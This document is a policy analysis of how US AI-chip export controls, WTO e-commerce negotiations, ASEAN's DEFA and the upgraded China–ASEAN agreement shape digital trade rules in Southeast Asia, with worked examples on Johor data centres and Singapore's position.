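Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has become Southeast Asia's fastest-growing centre for this business. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

Suppose a Shanghai company that sells customer-service chatbots wants to rent 1,000 H200s from a Malaysian operator in Johor to train a new model. Neither company is on an American blacklist, the work has no military purpose, and the chips arrived legally in 2025.

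Before 19 November 2026, this arrangement would generally have been lawful under American rules, because renting computing power did not count as exporting chips. The Bureau had warned in May 2025 that it might require a licence if an operator knew that a model was for weapons or military intelligence, but that warning did not cover a customer-service chatbot. Morrison Foerster adds that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements, so operators cannot be certain that the Bureau will leave old contracts alone.

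Data rules cover the company's training records but give it no right to rent chips. If the records include personal information about people in China, Chinese law may require a standard contract or a security assessment before the records leave Shanghai, and RCEP lets China judge whether that requirement is necessary. If they include Malaysian customers, Malaysia's privacy law applies when the company sends them to Shanghai. RCEP limits Malaysia's power to block that transfer if the company counts as a Chinese service supplier or investor. The CPTPP does not protect the Shanghai company as such, because China is not a member.

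American export rules cover the chips, even though they are in Malaysia and neither company is American. The 1,000 H200s have a combined processing performance of about 15.8 million units, which is above the threshold. If the rental is new, supplying the company would be a change of use. Morrison Foerster explains that the control applies to such changes after the original export, so the operator would need a licence. If the rental began before the rule appeared, the operator has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

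The company could not avoid this by renting through a Singapore subsidiary, because the rule is based on the ultimate parent. Splitting the chips between two sites would not help either if they were linked and worked as one system. The result depends on who operates the data centre, who rents the chips and what they use them for. In each case below, the operator is buying new chips and has only one customer.

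| Operator and customer | Licence because the chips go to Malaysia? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator, Malaysian hospital group | Yes | No |
| American operator, Malaysian hospital group | No, if the required reports are made | No |
| American operator, Shanghai company renting 1,000 H200s | No, if the required reports are made | Yes |
| Malaysian operator, Shanghai company renting 500 H200s | Yes | No |
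| Malaysian operator, Chinese online shop using 1,000 H200s to recommend products | Yes | No, because commercial recommendation systems are exempt |

The bilateral deal is not in force, so it adds nothing yet. If it took effect, and if its phrase "in force" covered later controls, article 5.2 would require Malaysia to adopt similar controls in its own law. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for exporting or transshipping advanced American chips, but that rule does not cover people who use chips in Malaysia from abroad. The deal's promise of data transfers "across trusted borders" would not help the Shanghai company, because it concerns trade with the United States.

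Under China's draft, the company might also need a Chinese export licence to copy a model of more than 2 trillion parameters onto the Johor servers. The simplified procedure is for companies that operate their own computing centres abroad, so a customer renting someone else's may not qualify. The company would then need China's permission for the model, while the operator would need another government's permission for the chips.

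The company could avoid both by training its model in China and serving Malaysian shops over the internet. China has fewer advanced chips, so this may cost more or produce a weaker model. But Malaysian customers' questions would then go to servers in China, where Washington least wants them, and RCEP would partly protect the transfer. The controls on computing power could therefore lead to more Southeast Asian data going to China.

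The bulk data rule matters in Johor if an American company uses the same data centre. A clinic chain that stored the health records of 15,000 Americans there would face no special restriction while the operator was Malaysian-owned. If Chinese investors bought half of the operator, the clinic chain would have to follow the American security requirements or move the records.

Malaysia has already gone further than the treaty requires. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, along with six related companies. Megaspeed has denied the allegations. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data centres to be told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The US blacklist mainly restricts supplying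 listed companies with items under US export controls, and does not by itself prohibit a Malaysian landlord from renting them a building. Malaysia acted without a binding duty under article 5.2, which suggests that its need for chips matters more than the treaty text.

### Do controls support open trade rules or weaken them?

David Feith's 2022 formula of more digital trade with friends and less with rivals treats open data rules and export controls as parts of one strategy. Open rules bring partners' data and customers to American companies, and controls stop China from benefiting from the same openness. The Johor example partly supports this argument. If Washington had had no way to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips there, it might have refused to let the chips go to Malaysia at all. Restricting certain customers can therefore make it safer to sell to everyone else.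 Advocates could add that Malaysia's quick action against Megaspeed shows partners will cooperate.

Critics can point to how often the rules have changed, since a data centre takes years to build and pay for. In less than two years the United States announced quotas for most of the world, dropped them, opened a route for chip sales to China and introduced licences for four Southeast Asian countries. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor quoted by Mustaffa, says projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply could struggle to find funding. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data centre project thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This was one person's guess within days of the rule, and nobody yet has figures to test it. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2%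 of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, but those approvals came before the rule.

The controls also weaken American negotiators' long-standing argument to Asian governments that a server's location should not matter, because a company can reach the best one over the internet. A Malaysian official who has to ask Washington for chips may conclude that control of the server matters a great deal, and that some computing power should come from suppliers Washington cannot cut off. Huawei would like to be one of those suppliers, though it makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

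Whether the policies support each other seems to depend mostly on whom a control targets. The licence for large Chinese customers fits reasonably well with open trade among partners, because a Malaysian operator can avoid it by choosing other customers. The licence for exports to Malaysia conflicts with open trade, because a Malaysian operator that serves only Malaysian hospitals still needs one and its American competitor does not. Defenders of the second licence can fairly argue that it guards against smuggling, since a buyer can lie about its customers. But that risk would justify checking operators individually, and the nationality of an operator's parent company is a crude substitute for such checks.

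The Bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still extend the exemption to operators from other countries that pass an audit. It could also link the exemption to article 5.2, giving governments that align their controls easier access to chips. Malaysia would then have a reason other than tariffs to ratify its agreement.

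## Where exclusive agreements collide with WTO rule-making

A new rule for the whole World Trade Organization normally needs the consent of all 166 members, so any one of them, including China, India and the United States, can block it. Governments that want digital rules have therefore signed treaties with chosen partners outside the WTO, and have also negotiated inside it in a group that any member can join. The WTO's most-favoured-nation rule limits what they can reserve for their chosen partners.

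### How China and the United States came to negotiate together

WTO members first took up electronic commerce in 1998, when they set up a work programme to study it. The programme includes every member and has produced much discussion but no new treaty rules. In December 2017, 71 members decided to explore negotiations among themselves. They began formal talks in January 2019. Australia, Japan and Singapore led the talks, and China joined.

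Jose and Kaukab (2025), in *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization*, draw on work by the trade lawyer Henry Gao to explain why China joined the e-commerce talks. China thought the talks could revive the WTO as a negotiating forum, and it wanted a flexible framework that took account of developing countries. The United States wanted to spread the rules on data and source code that it had already written into the TPP. Each country probably also preferred to take part rather than let the other draft the rules.

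The participants aimed for a "high standard outcome" with "as many WTO Members as possible". These aims were hard to combine because China was least likely to accept the strictest American proposals. India never joined, but the group grew to 91 members, which account for more than 90% of world trade, according to Grieger (2024), a researcher at the European Parliament.

### What the 2024 text contains

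On 26 July 2024 the three conveners published an Agreement on Electronic Commerce with the support of 82 participants. Most of its 38 articles concern paperwork and consumer protection in online trade. Governments may not reject a contract or signature just because it is electronic, although they can make exceptions in their own laws. They must accept electronic customs forms, ban online fraud, limit spam and have some legal framework for protecting personal data. They may not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions between members of the agreement.

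The WTO e-commerce text has no free-flow clause, no ban on data localisation and no protection for source code. Jose and Kaukab write that the American withdrawal of October 2023 led to the removal of the data provisions altogether. The conveners acknowledged in the WTO's *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce* (2024) that the text left out "some issues of importance to digital trade".

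Nine participants did not endorse the text: Brazil, Colombia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Paraguay, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States. The American ambassador said it needed more work and mentioned the security exception. The text borrows the WTO's existing security exception. According to Jose and Kaukab, the United States seems to want one that is entirely self-judging and that no other member can challenge. RCEP already gives China that freedom for its data rules. China could accept a narrower exception at the WTO more easily because the WTO text places no direct limit on its data localisation laws.

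### India's objection

The supporters wanted to add the agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, which holds agreements that bind only the members that accept them. This would let them use the WTO's staff and dispute system, but it requires a consensus of all members. In February 2025 seven members objected: Bangladesh, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Turkey.

Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey had taken part in the talks, but Indonesia and Turkey opposed a permanent ban on customs duties, and Brazil considered the help for developing countries too weak. India was concerned about the WTO itself, arguing that the agreement could undermine the 1998 work programme, which includes all members. Other critics fear that powerful members will negotiate what interests them in small groups and lose any reason to return to subjects such as agriculture, where poorer members want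 concessions. The majority in a smaller group can also tell a government that dislikes its terms to stay out.

As its supporters point out, the agreement places no obligations on India. But companies and regulators may still treat it as the normal standard, even though India had no part in writing it. India's veto does not prevent this. It mainly keeps the agreement out of WTO law, where India would have more say over how the members run it.

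India may be open to a compromise. At the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, Indian commerce minister Piyush Goyal called for guardrails and legal safeguards in connection with a similar agreement on investment. IELP Blog's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (2026) suggests putting them in a declaration that all members would approve. By October, India had circulated its own paper on safeguards for agreements among some members, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

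### Going ahead without consensus

On 28 March 2026 the agreement's supporters announced that they would bring it into force among themselves without waiting for India, and would keep seeking its inclusion in Annex 4. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) lists 40 participants, including China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Australia and five ASEAN members: Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore. Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam are not on the list.

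The E-Commerce Agreement needs 45 acceptances to enter into force. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. In June the supporters discussed reaching that number by mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. Until the agreement is added to Annex 4, its parties will settle disputes under a procedure copied from the WTO's, with arbitrators hearing appeals.

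Any WTO member may accept the agreement, and existing members cannot veto a newcomer as they can in the CPTPP. But when a government joins, article 34 allows either it or an existing member to refuse to apply the agreement to the other. If the United States joined, it could refuse to apply the agreement to China, and China could do the same to Taiwan.

The interim plan produced some unusual alliances. At a July 2026 meeting of the WTO's General Council, China and Singapore defended it, while the United States joined India, Pakistan and Brazil in questioning its status. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) quotes the American view that the agreement is "not a WTO agreement". Pakistan said it had no problem with the substance, but objected that the group planned to use the WTO's staff and its director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala,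 without asking the other members.

Okonjo-Iweala had agreed to keep the official record of acceptances, and said that neither international law nor WTO rules prevented this. In October the United States criticised her for it again, and the EU defended her. Jane Kelsey, a law professor critical of the agreement, says in an article from the Third World Network, an advocacy group, that a treaty outside the WTO would be fairly uncontroversial. She objects to presenting this one as a WTO instrument, which is a stronger complaint than arguing that the participants may not make a treaty at all.

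### The ban on customs duties

The 1998 decision that set up the work programme also contained a moratorium, a temporary promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Without it, Indonesia could try to charge a duty when the Jakarta shop downloads foreign software, much as it does on imported shirts. Members kept renewing the promise, usually for about two years at a time. In 2024 they extended it until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

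Supporters of the moratorium say duties would raise costs for small businesses, and that customs officers would struggle to value a download. A government that needs revenue can instead charge value-added tax on both foreign and domestic software. Opponents, led for years by India and South Africa, answer that many poor countries depend on customs revenue and lack the systems to collect such taxes online. They also object that members never agreed on what an "electronic transmission" is. If a factory downloads a design and prints a machine part, the moratorium might cover a product that used to be imported and subject to duty.

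The United States wanted a permanent moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions and used its bilateral deals to build support for it. Jose and Kaukab report that all of these deals, including those with Malaysia, Cambodia and Japan, contain a commitment to a permanent moratorium. Indonesia had opposed one in the e-commerce talks, but promised in a July 2025 joint statement with the United States to support it at the WTO.

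The USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reported that 164 members agreed in Yaoundé to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, but that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. Indonesia was therefore no longer blocking it, which is some evidence that the bilateral pledges worked. However, India also dropped its opposition, and it had no such agreement in force with Washington.

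Each side turned down an extension that the other would accept, so USTR's account of the failure covers only one side's refusal. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reports that Brazil would accept a renewal of about two years, but the United States refused. Delegates who spoke anonymously to the Third World Network mostly blamed American strategy. According to IISD, a think tank, the dispute also held up a plan for WTO reform, because its adoption depended on a deal on the duties.

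The WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed on 30 March. Turkey dropped its opposition in May, but Brazil still refused a four-year extension. On 7 May the United States and more than a dozen others, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, promised one another not to charge the duties, according to Reuters' *19 members of the WTO, including US, agree among themselves not to* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Joint Statement on Electronic Commerce and Commitment to Maintain Moratorium* (2026) lists Malaysia among the members, but not China or the EU. In October the General Council again took no decision on the global moratorium.

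Asian countries now have overlapping promises on customs duties for electronic transmissions. Japan, Malaysia and Singapore belong to the American group and have also backed the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which China supports. The lapse of the WTO moratorium does not itself impose any duties. CPTPP members still cannot charge one another these duties, while RCEP members promised only to keep their current practice and may adjust it after later WTO decisions. The lapse therefore probably matters more for Indonesia, which is outside the CPTPP, than for Malaysia.

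### When may a government favour its partners?

Whether other WTO members can claim the benefits of a promise limited to 19 countries depends first on whether the promise gives anyone an advantage in practice. For goods, the most-favoured-nation rule covers customs duties, border formalities and rules on sale. For services, it covers any measure that affects trade.

Many digital commitments don't favour companies from the countries that sign them. If Singapore promises New Zealand that it will recognise electronic signatures, and then passes a law that recognises everyone's, India has no grounds for complaint because its companies get the same treatment as New Zealand's. New Zealand gains only the right to enforce the promise. A problem arises if Singapore limits the benefit to New Zealand's companies.

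A government that discriminates can try to rely on the exceptions for regional agreements. For goods, members of a free trade area must remove duties and other restrictive rules on "substantially all the trade" between them. For services, an agreement must have "substantial sectoral coverage" and remove substantially all discrimination between its members in the sectors it covers. Neither kind of agreement may raise barriers to outsiders. Developing countries have a looser exception for goods they trade among themselves.

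A treaty limited to digital trade will struggle to meet these conditions on its own, because it usually leaves ordinary tariffs untouched and barely covers sectors such as construction or transport. Supporters of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce face the same difficulty while the agreement remains outside Annex 4. Jose and Kaukab note that they would have to check whether a separate treaty met the conditions for regional agreements. But members rarely challenge one another's trade agreements on this ground, so there is little case law to indicate how strictly a panel would apply the conditions to a digital treaty.

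The WTO's security exception can excuse discrimination too, but wanting to limit a rival's influence is not enough. The exception mainly covers war and similar emergencies, nuclear materials, and supplies for armed forces. In December 2022 several panels rejected American security defences for steel and aluminium tariffs and for a labelling rule on goods from Hong Kong, because they found no emergency serious enough. The United States does not accept that panels may decide this. A government that blocked Chinese equipment from a military network would have a much better defence than one that gave a tax break only to American cloud companies.

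### A pact like DEPA

Most of DEPA easily complies with WTO rules. Its article on AI gives no company an advantage, and its members can apply their privacy and online fraud laws to everyone. Its rules on electronic trade documents could lead to a breach if, for example, New Zealand accepted a digital certificate from Singapore but rejected an equally reliable one from India and insisted on paper. New Zealand could avoid this by accepting India's certificate too.

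If Chile applied the data articles only to DEPA countries, so that their companies could send customer records abroad but Indian companies could not, India could also claim equal treatment for its services. Chile might justify the restriction on privacy grounds, but it would have to show why an Indian company posed a greater risk.

DEPA's members also have a good fallback argument. They could argue that any preference under DEPA is part of a broader liberalisation among them, which the exception for services lets a panel consider. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore all belong to the CPTPP, and South Korea has a free trade agreement with each of them. China has free trade agreements with all four, so it could make the same argument if it joined DEPA. The United States and Japan would have a weaker defence of their 2019 digital agreement, because they have only a small tariff deal alongside it.

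### A US reciprocal trade agreement

The reciprocal agreements are harder to defend, starting with their tariffs. Indonesia promised to remove duties on about 99% of American products, while the United States would have kept a 19% tariff on most Indonesian ones. A free trade area has to remove duties in both directions, so this agreement would not qualify as one. If Indonesia admitted American machinery duty-free but charged the usual duty on the same machinery from China, it would probably breach the most-favoured-nation rule. The tariff ceilings that Washington proposed in November 2026 have the same weakness, because a Vietnamese product could face a higher rate than an identical Malaysian one.

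The clearest problem among the digital clauses is Malaysia's promise to exempt American cloud and social media companies from payments into a domestic fund. If Malaysia collected the money from Alibaba Cloud but not from Amazon, China could complain. The agreement covers too little trade in services to qualify easily for the WTO's exception for regional agreements. Malaysia could solve the problem by exempting every foreign company, but American companies would then lose their advantage over Chinese ones. The same applies to the ban on demanding source code, since Malaysia can comply with WTO rules by protecting every company's code.

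If Malaysia copied an American import restriction under article 5.1, it would need its own security defence. A panel would ask what emergency Malaysia faced and how the restriction protected Malaysia's essential security, and Malaysia could not answer by citing a request from Washington.

The risk of losing a case falls more on Malaysia than on the United States. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of its judges, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case unresolved. The United States made such an appeal after a 2020 panel ruled against its Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods. But Malaysia and China have both joined an arrangement that sends appeals to arbitrators, so China could obtain a final ruling against Malaysia. The United States also wants to change the most-favoured-nation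 rule. Trade β Blog reports that the United States repeated this priority at the October General Council meeting.

### Do small clubs help or hinder the WTO?

Advocates say small agreements produce rules that the WTO later adopts. A few willing governments can try out a clause and show others that it does little harm. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, has described rules for all members as "Plan A" and agreements among some of them as "Plan B", according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Critics reply that governments with a satisfactory Plan B have less reason to make concessions to China at the WTO.

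The clauses in the 2024 text offer a way to test both views.

| Subject | Earlier agreements | WTO text |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic customs forms | Members must try to accept them (CPTPP) or must accept them, with two exceptions (DEPA) | Must accept them, with two very similar exceptions |
| UN model law on electronic transactions | Must follow its principles (CPTPP) | Must try to follow them |
| Customs duties on transmissions | Banned (CPTPP) | Banned between members |
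| Ethical frameworks for AI | Must try to promote them (DEPA) | Nothing |
| Data transfers and local servers | Strict rules (CPTPP) or rules with self-judging exceptions (RCEP) | Nothing |
| Source code | Protected for mass-market software (CPTPP) | Nothing |

The article on customs forms is the best evidence for the advocates, because the WTO text is firmer than the CPTPP's and its exceptions closely follow DEPA's. Singapore helped write DEPA and run the WTO talks, so it may have carried the wording from one to the other, though it might have proposed the same article without DEPA. The wording on the UN model law is weaker in the WTO text, which suggests that a larger group often has to accept weaker terms.

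China had also accepted RCEP provisions on many of the subjects that survived the WTO negotiations, including electronic signatures, consumer protection, spam and privacy. An agreement that includes China can therefore help prepare for WTO rules at least as well as one that excludes it. The CPTPP's stricter data rules had bound several participants in the WTO talks since 2018, but that did not persuade China to accept such rules.

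That failure does not prove the critics right, because the United States withdrew its proposals for domestic reasons before anyone could learn what China might have accepted. The United States also had no large digital trade agreement in Asia to fall back on. Japan, Singapore and Australia had more such agreements than almost anyone, yet they ran the WTO talks and kept going after the United States pulled back. If small agreements removed the reason to negotiate with China, these three should have been among the first to lose interest.

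A narrower version of the criticism is more convincing. Because the CPTPP already protected data flows among its members, they could give up a WTO clause on data flows without losing much in the short term. Countries without that protection, such as the Philippines, had more to lose from the omission but less influence over the talks. The American record since 2025 also partly supports the critics. Washington used its bilateral deals to gather votes for a global ban on customs duties, as the advocates would hope, but when that effort failed, it set up a group without China.

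The data clauses could still return. Members of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce must review it within two years of its entry into force, and article 35 lets them reopen issues left over from the earlier drafts. China could take part in that review if it ratifies the agreement. The United States could attend the agreement's committee only as an observer unless it also joins.

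## How Southeast Asia and China have responded

Most Southeast Asian governments have responded to the contest over digital rules by signing agreements with both the United States and China, and with one another. On 24 October 2025, ministers in Kuala Lumpur announced that they had substantially concluded ASEAN's own digital pact, DEFA (ASEAN, 2025). Within four days Malaysia, then the chair of ASEAN, had signed its agreement with the United States and, with the rest of ASEAN, the upgraded agreement with China.

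### Hedging, neutrality and alignment

Political scientists call this hedging. A government hedges when it keeps binding ties with both powers so that it can rely on one if the other turns against it. A neutral government need not have such ties with either. An aligned government takes on duties to one power that are aimed at the other, as Malaysia would if its promise to follow American export controls took effect.

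Almost every government talks to both Washington and Beijing, so hedging means little unless the ties to both are binding. By this standard, Malaysia's hedge on digital rules is incomplete. RCEP binds it to China, but its agreement with the United States is not in force. Hasan Muhammad (2026) writes in *China and ASEAN Bet Their Next Trillion on Paperwork*, a column on the state-run site China Economic Net, that Malaysia was still waiting in November for the United States to propose amendments.

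The region's trade explains much of this behaviour. Muhammad cites Chinese official figures showing $1.05 trillion in trade between China and ASEAN in 2025, and about two-thirds of the goods traded in the first half of 2026 were parts and other factory inputs. But the United States is still the largest single-country market for ASEAN's goods exports, as Euronews reports in *China and ASEAN deepen economic ties* (2026). A Vietnamese factory that buys components from China and sells finished products to the United States cannot easily do without either country.

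### Three years of talks on DEFA

ASEAN's 2019 e-commerce agreement, which the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) will replace, had weak data rules. Members agreed to work towards fewer barriers to data flows, and not to require companies to keep servers in their territory unless their own laws did.

Talks on the pact began in September 2023. In its negotiating framework, ASEAN (2023) said the pact would reaffirm the group's "Centrality", its word for keeping Southeast Asian governments at the centre of regional diplomacy. The October 2025 announcement came after 14 rounds, according to JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency, but the talks continued until a 21st round in May 2026. Before that final round, an Indonesian official told the state news agency Antara (2026) that the text was "not yet perfect" but that members had to finish it and review it periodically.

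Trade ministers from all 11 members signed DEFA on 14 November 2026, and it is due to enter into force 180 days later, on 13 May 2027. Some members may not have completed their national approvals by then. The day after the signing, 蕃新聞 found no published ratification procedure. Approvals can also be slow: the Philippine Senate approved RCEP only in February 2023, more than a year after it had taken effect for its first members. ASEAN has not publicly explained what happens if a member is late.

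ASEAN is not known to have published the text either. During the talks, digital rights groups, labour organisations and consumer advocates complained in a joint letter that they had no access to the drafts (Consumers' Association of Penang, *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement*). Similar groups asked for access again in September 2026 and called for stronger safeguards for privacy, workers and governments' freedom to regulate (Liang, 2026, *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact*). For now, officials' descriptions are the best evidence of what members have promised.

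### What DEFA may change for data

DEFA's effect depends mainly on its exceptions. *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), a page the digital rights group EngageMedia wrote before the signing, described a choice between exceptions that a tribunal can review, like the CPTPP's, and self-judging ones, like RCEP's.

Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam are already bound to one another by the CPTPP's stricter data rules. The other ASEAN members are bound by RCEP's, except Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in 2025. If DEFA copied RCEP's exceptions, its data articles would therefore add little to existing law. If it let a tribunal decide whether a restriction is necessary, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines would have to justify their data restrictions to other ASEAN members in a way they never have before.

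The available descriptions suggest a fairly loose text. techUK's *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, a note from a British trade association, says the pact preserves meaningful "policy space" for members whose domestic politics require it. Indonesia, for example, has kept the right to require customs declarations for digital imports. The note also says that several members have long been cautious about data localisation, so companies should not expect uniform rules overnight. *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (Nuval, 2026) gives the Philippine account, which is that the data provisions will support "the responsible movement of information", a phrase that could describe almost any privacy law.

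Recent national laws support the same conclusion. The OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation* finds that data localisation is becoming more common and more restrictive across ASEAN, and names Indonesia and Vietnam as countries that could loosen their rules. Governments that have been adding such laws are unlikely to have agreed to give them up.

DEFA's most unusual feature is that members who are ready can start a project and let others join later. Cepeda reports that Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, gave the example of countries working together to ease data flows in particular sectors, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. For instance, Singapore and Malaysia might let logistics companies send customer records between the two countries under a common privacy contract, and Thailand could join once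 its regulator was satisfied. ASEAN's 2007 charter already lets some members delay an economic commitment if all members agree, a formula known as "ASEAN minus X".

Gan said this flexibility means ASEAN need not move at the pace of its slowest member. But the members most likely to wait are those with localisation laws, where a data arrangement would make the most difference. If Indonesia stayed out of an arrangement for retailers, the shop in Jakarta would gain nothing from it.

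Policymakers hope DEFA will help raise the region's digital economy to as much as $2 trillion by 2030, about double the level projected on current trends, according to *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026). But a report by Google, Temasek and Bain, cited by Cepeda, puts the digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and forecasts that it will pass $1 trillion only by 2035. The two forecasts must be measuring different things, and neither shows how much the data articles would contribute.

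DEFA leaves China out because China is not in ASEAN, but it probably will not shut out Chinese companies. If it uses the same definition of a company as earlier agreements, a Chinese group's subsidiary that does real business in Singapore would count as Singaporean. In *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation*, a guest column for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Pitlo (2026) expects Chinese companies to share in the growth. Alibaba, for example, controls Lazada, a Singapore-based shopping platform.

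### The upgraded China–ASEAN agreement

Chinese officials describe their own agreement with ASEAN modestly. A senior commerce ministry official said it carries no direct market-access concessions, according to Muhammad, and the ministry calls it a move from "market opening" to "institutional building". Much of it concerns standards and customs procedures. For example, China and ASEAN can recognise each other's test results, so a Thai manufacturer need not have the same charger tested twice.

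The agreement's data rules go beyond aligning standards. The treaty text, published as Enterprise Singapore's *Chapter 9 Digital Economy*, bars governments from blocking data transfers for a covered person's business or requiring local servers. These articles repeat RCEP's almost word for word, including the self-judging exceptions and the rule against disputing security measures. The chapter provides only for cooperation on AI.

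The China–ASEAN chapter's main legal advance over RCEP is in dispute settlement. Tribunals will be able to hear disputes about data after five years, without any further decision, whereas RCEP's members promised only to reconsider whether tribunals should hear them.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | The agreement takes effect |
| 1 January 2027 | The data articles start to apply to Vietnam, and to Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar unless they need until 2030 |
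| By 1 December 2028 | China and ASEAN start talks on source code, digital products and encryption, unless they agree otherwise |
| 1 December 2031 | Tribunals can hear disputes about the data articles, except ones involving Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar |

China has accepted some outside review of its data restrictions, which it avoided in RCEP. For example, if in 2032 China let Thai companies send customer records home but stopped Malaysian companies from sending the same kind, Malaysia could complain of arbitrary discrimination and get a ruling. It could not argue that the restriction was unnecessary, because China decides that for itself, and China could probably end the case by calling the restriction a security measure. The dispute procedure dates from 2004 and is not known to have produced any cases.

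In the chapter, as in RCEP, governments promise to keep their current practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions. The chapter's article on this cites a March 2024 WTO decision that has since lapsed, but the promise probably still holds because WTO ministers have made no further decision that would let a government change its practice.

The text gives some support to Ken Heydon's worry that a deal between China and ASEAN would spread China's restrictive approach to data, since one more treaty now treats a government's own view of necessity as final. But it does not require any ASEAN member to restrict anything. ASEAN's agreement with Australia and New Zealand also has articles on data transfers and local servers, and DFAT's *Chapter 10 Electronic Commerce* shows that they share several of the Chinese chapter's exclusions, such as the one for government-held data. Some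 Southeast Asian governments wanted the freedom to require localisation well before China offered it in this chapter.

Seven ASEAN members had completed their procedures for the upgraded agreement with China by early August 2026. Muhammad contrasts this with Malaysia's stalled agreement with the United States and expects ASEAN governments to remember the difference. The comparison is a little unfair to Washington, because China has had to ask for little, and its agreement changes few laws and is much easier to ratify.

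### China's other offers on data

In November 2024, at its annual internet conference in Wuzhen, China launched the Global Cross-border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative, a non-binding statement of principles. It supports the free flow of data except where national security, the public interest or personal privacy is involved, and these exceptions are broad. It also opposes restrictions that single out particular countries or companies without evidence, which China often accuses the United States of imposing.

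More surprisingly, the initiative accepts that data restrictions should go no further than their objective requires. The CPTPP includes this test, but RCEP omits it, as does the China–ASEAN chapter signed almost a year after the initiative. So far, China has endorsed the test only in a document that no tribunal can apply. If China joined the CPTPP, as it has applied to do, it would have to accept the test as law.

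China also has a more commercial offer. Several Chinese cities have data exchanges, marketplaces where a company can sell others the right to use a dataset, such as anonymised shipping records. The exchange checks that the seller is allowed to offer the data, and AI developers are among the likely buyers. Most of this trade is domestic, but CNA's *China wants to trade data across borders as AI fuels demand* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a key focus of plans to expand abroad, in connection with a partnership involving Shenzhen's exchange and Zetrix, a Malaysian technology company. The business is young, and CNA notes that it is still unclear who owns the data, what it is worth and how to govern the trade.

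Zetrix is also working with a company from Guangxi, in southern China, on an AI centre. Muhammad reports that the centre's first planned service is mutual recognition of digital identities between Malaysia and China, starting in Guangxi. A Malaysian exporter might then be able to use its existing Malaysian digital identity to prove who it is to a Chinese buyer. Projects like this can create practical links without a new treaty, though few are far enough along to judge.

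Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and its founders established it in Shanghai a year later. According to Pitlo, the founders included Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. The other six ASEAN members, including Singapore and Vietnam, are not on his list. China and ASEAN have also designated 2027 as a year of AI cooperation.

China had another platform in 2026 as the host of APEC, with the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November. The host chooses the year's themes and leads the drafting, so it can put its preferred subjects before the 20 other economies. But APEC's decisions are not binding, and the United States or Taiwan could block any statement on data that it disliked.

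### Why Singapore keeps its agreements open to China

Singapore has written more of the region's digital rules than any other Southeast Asian government. It co-founded DEPA, signed digital agreements with Australia, Britain, South Korea and the EU, and helped run the WTO talks. It will chair ASEAN in 2027, when DEFA is due to take effect. Gan says Singapore's priorities will be deeper integration within ASEAN and more cooperation with outside partners. As chair, Singapore will be well placed to propose the first data arrangements among willing members, and governments that join later may have to accept terms it helped to set.

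Singapore has strong commercial reasons not to aim digital trade rules at China. Its trade in goods and services is worth about three times its annual output. American and Chinese companies both run regional businesses from the city, partly because they can reach customers and suppliers on either side of the US-China divide. If Asia split into two data zones, a company might need a separate base in each, and Singapore would lose part of its appeal as a regional base.

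The political reasons are similar. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that Asian countries do not want to be forced to choose between the United States and China. A small country also benefits when large ones accept rules that it can invoke against them. A data agreement that bound China would therefore be more useful to Singapore than one that bound only governments already inclined to comply.

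Unlike Malaysia, Singapore already has binding digital commitments to both the United States, through their 2004 trade agreement, and China, through RCEP. In 2024 it also began a digital policy dialogue with China that covers cross-border data.

This openness has had few drawbacks so far. DEPA's members have not had to accept or refuse China's application publicly, and either decision would cause Singapore much more difficulty than continued talks. Singapore's efforts to balance between China and the United States have not protected it from American suspicion, since Washington now requires licences for advanced chips going there.

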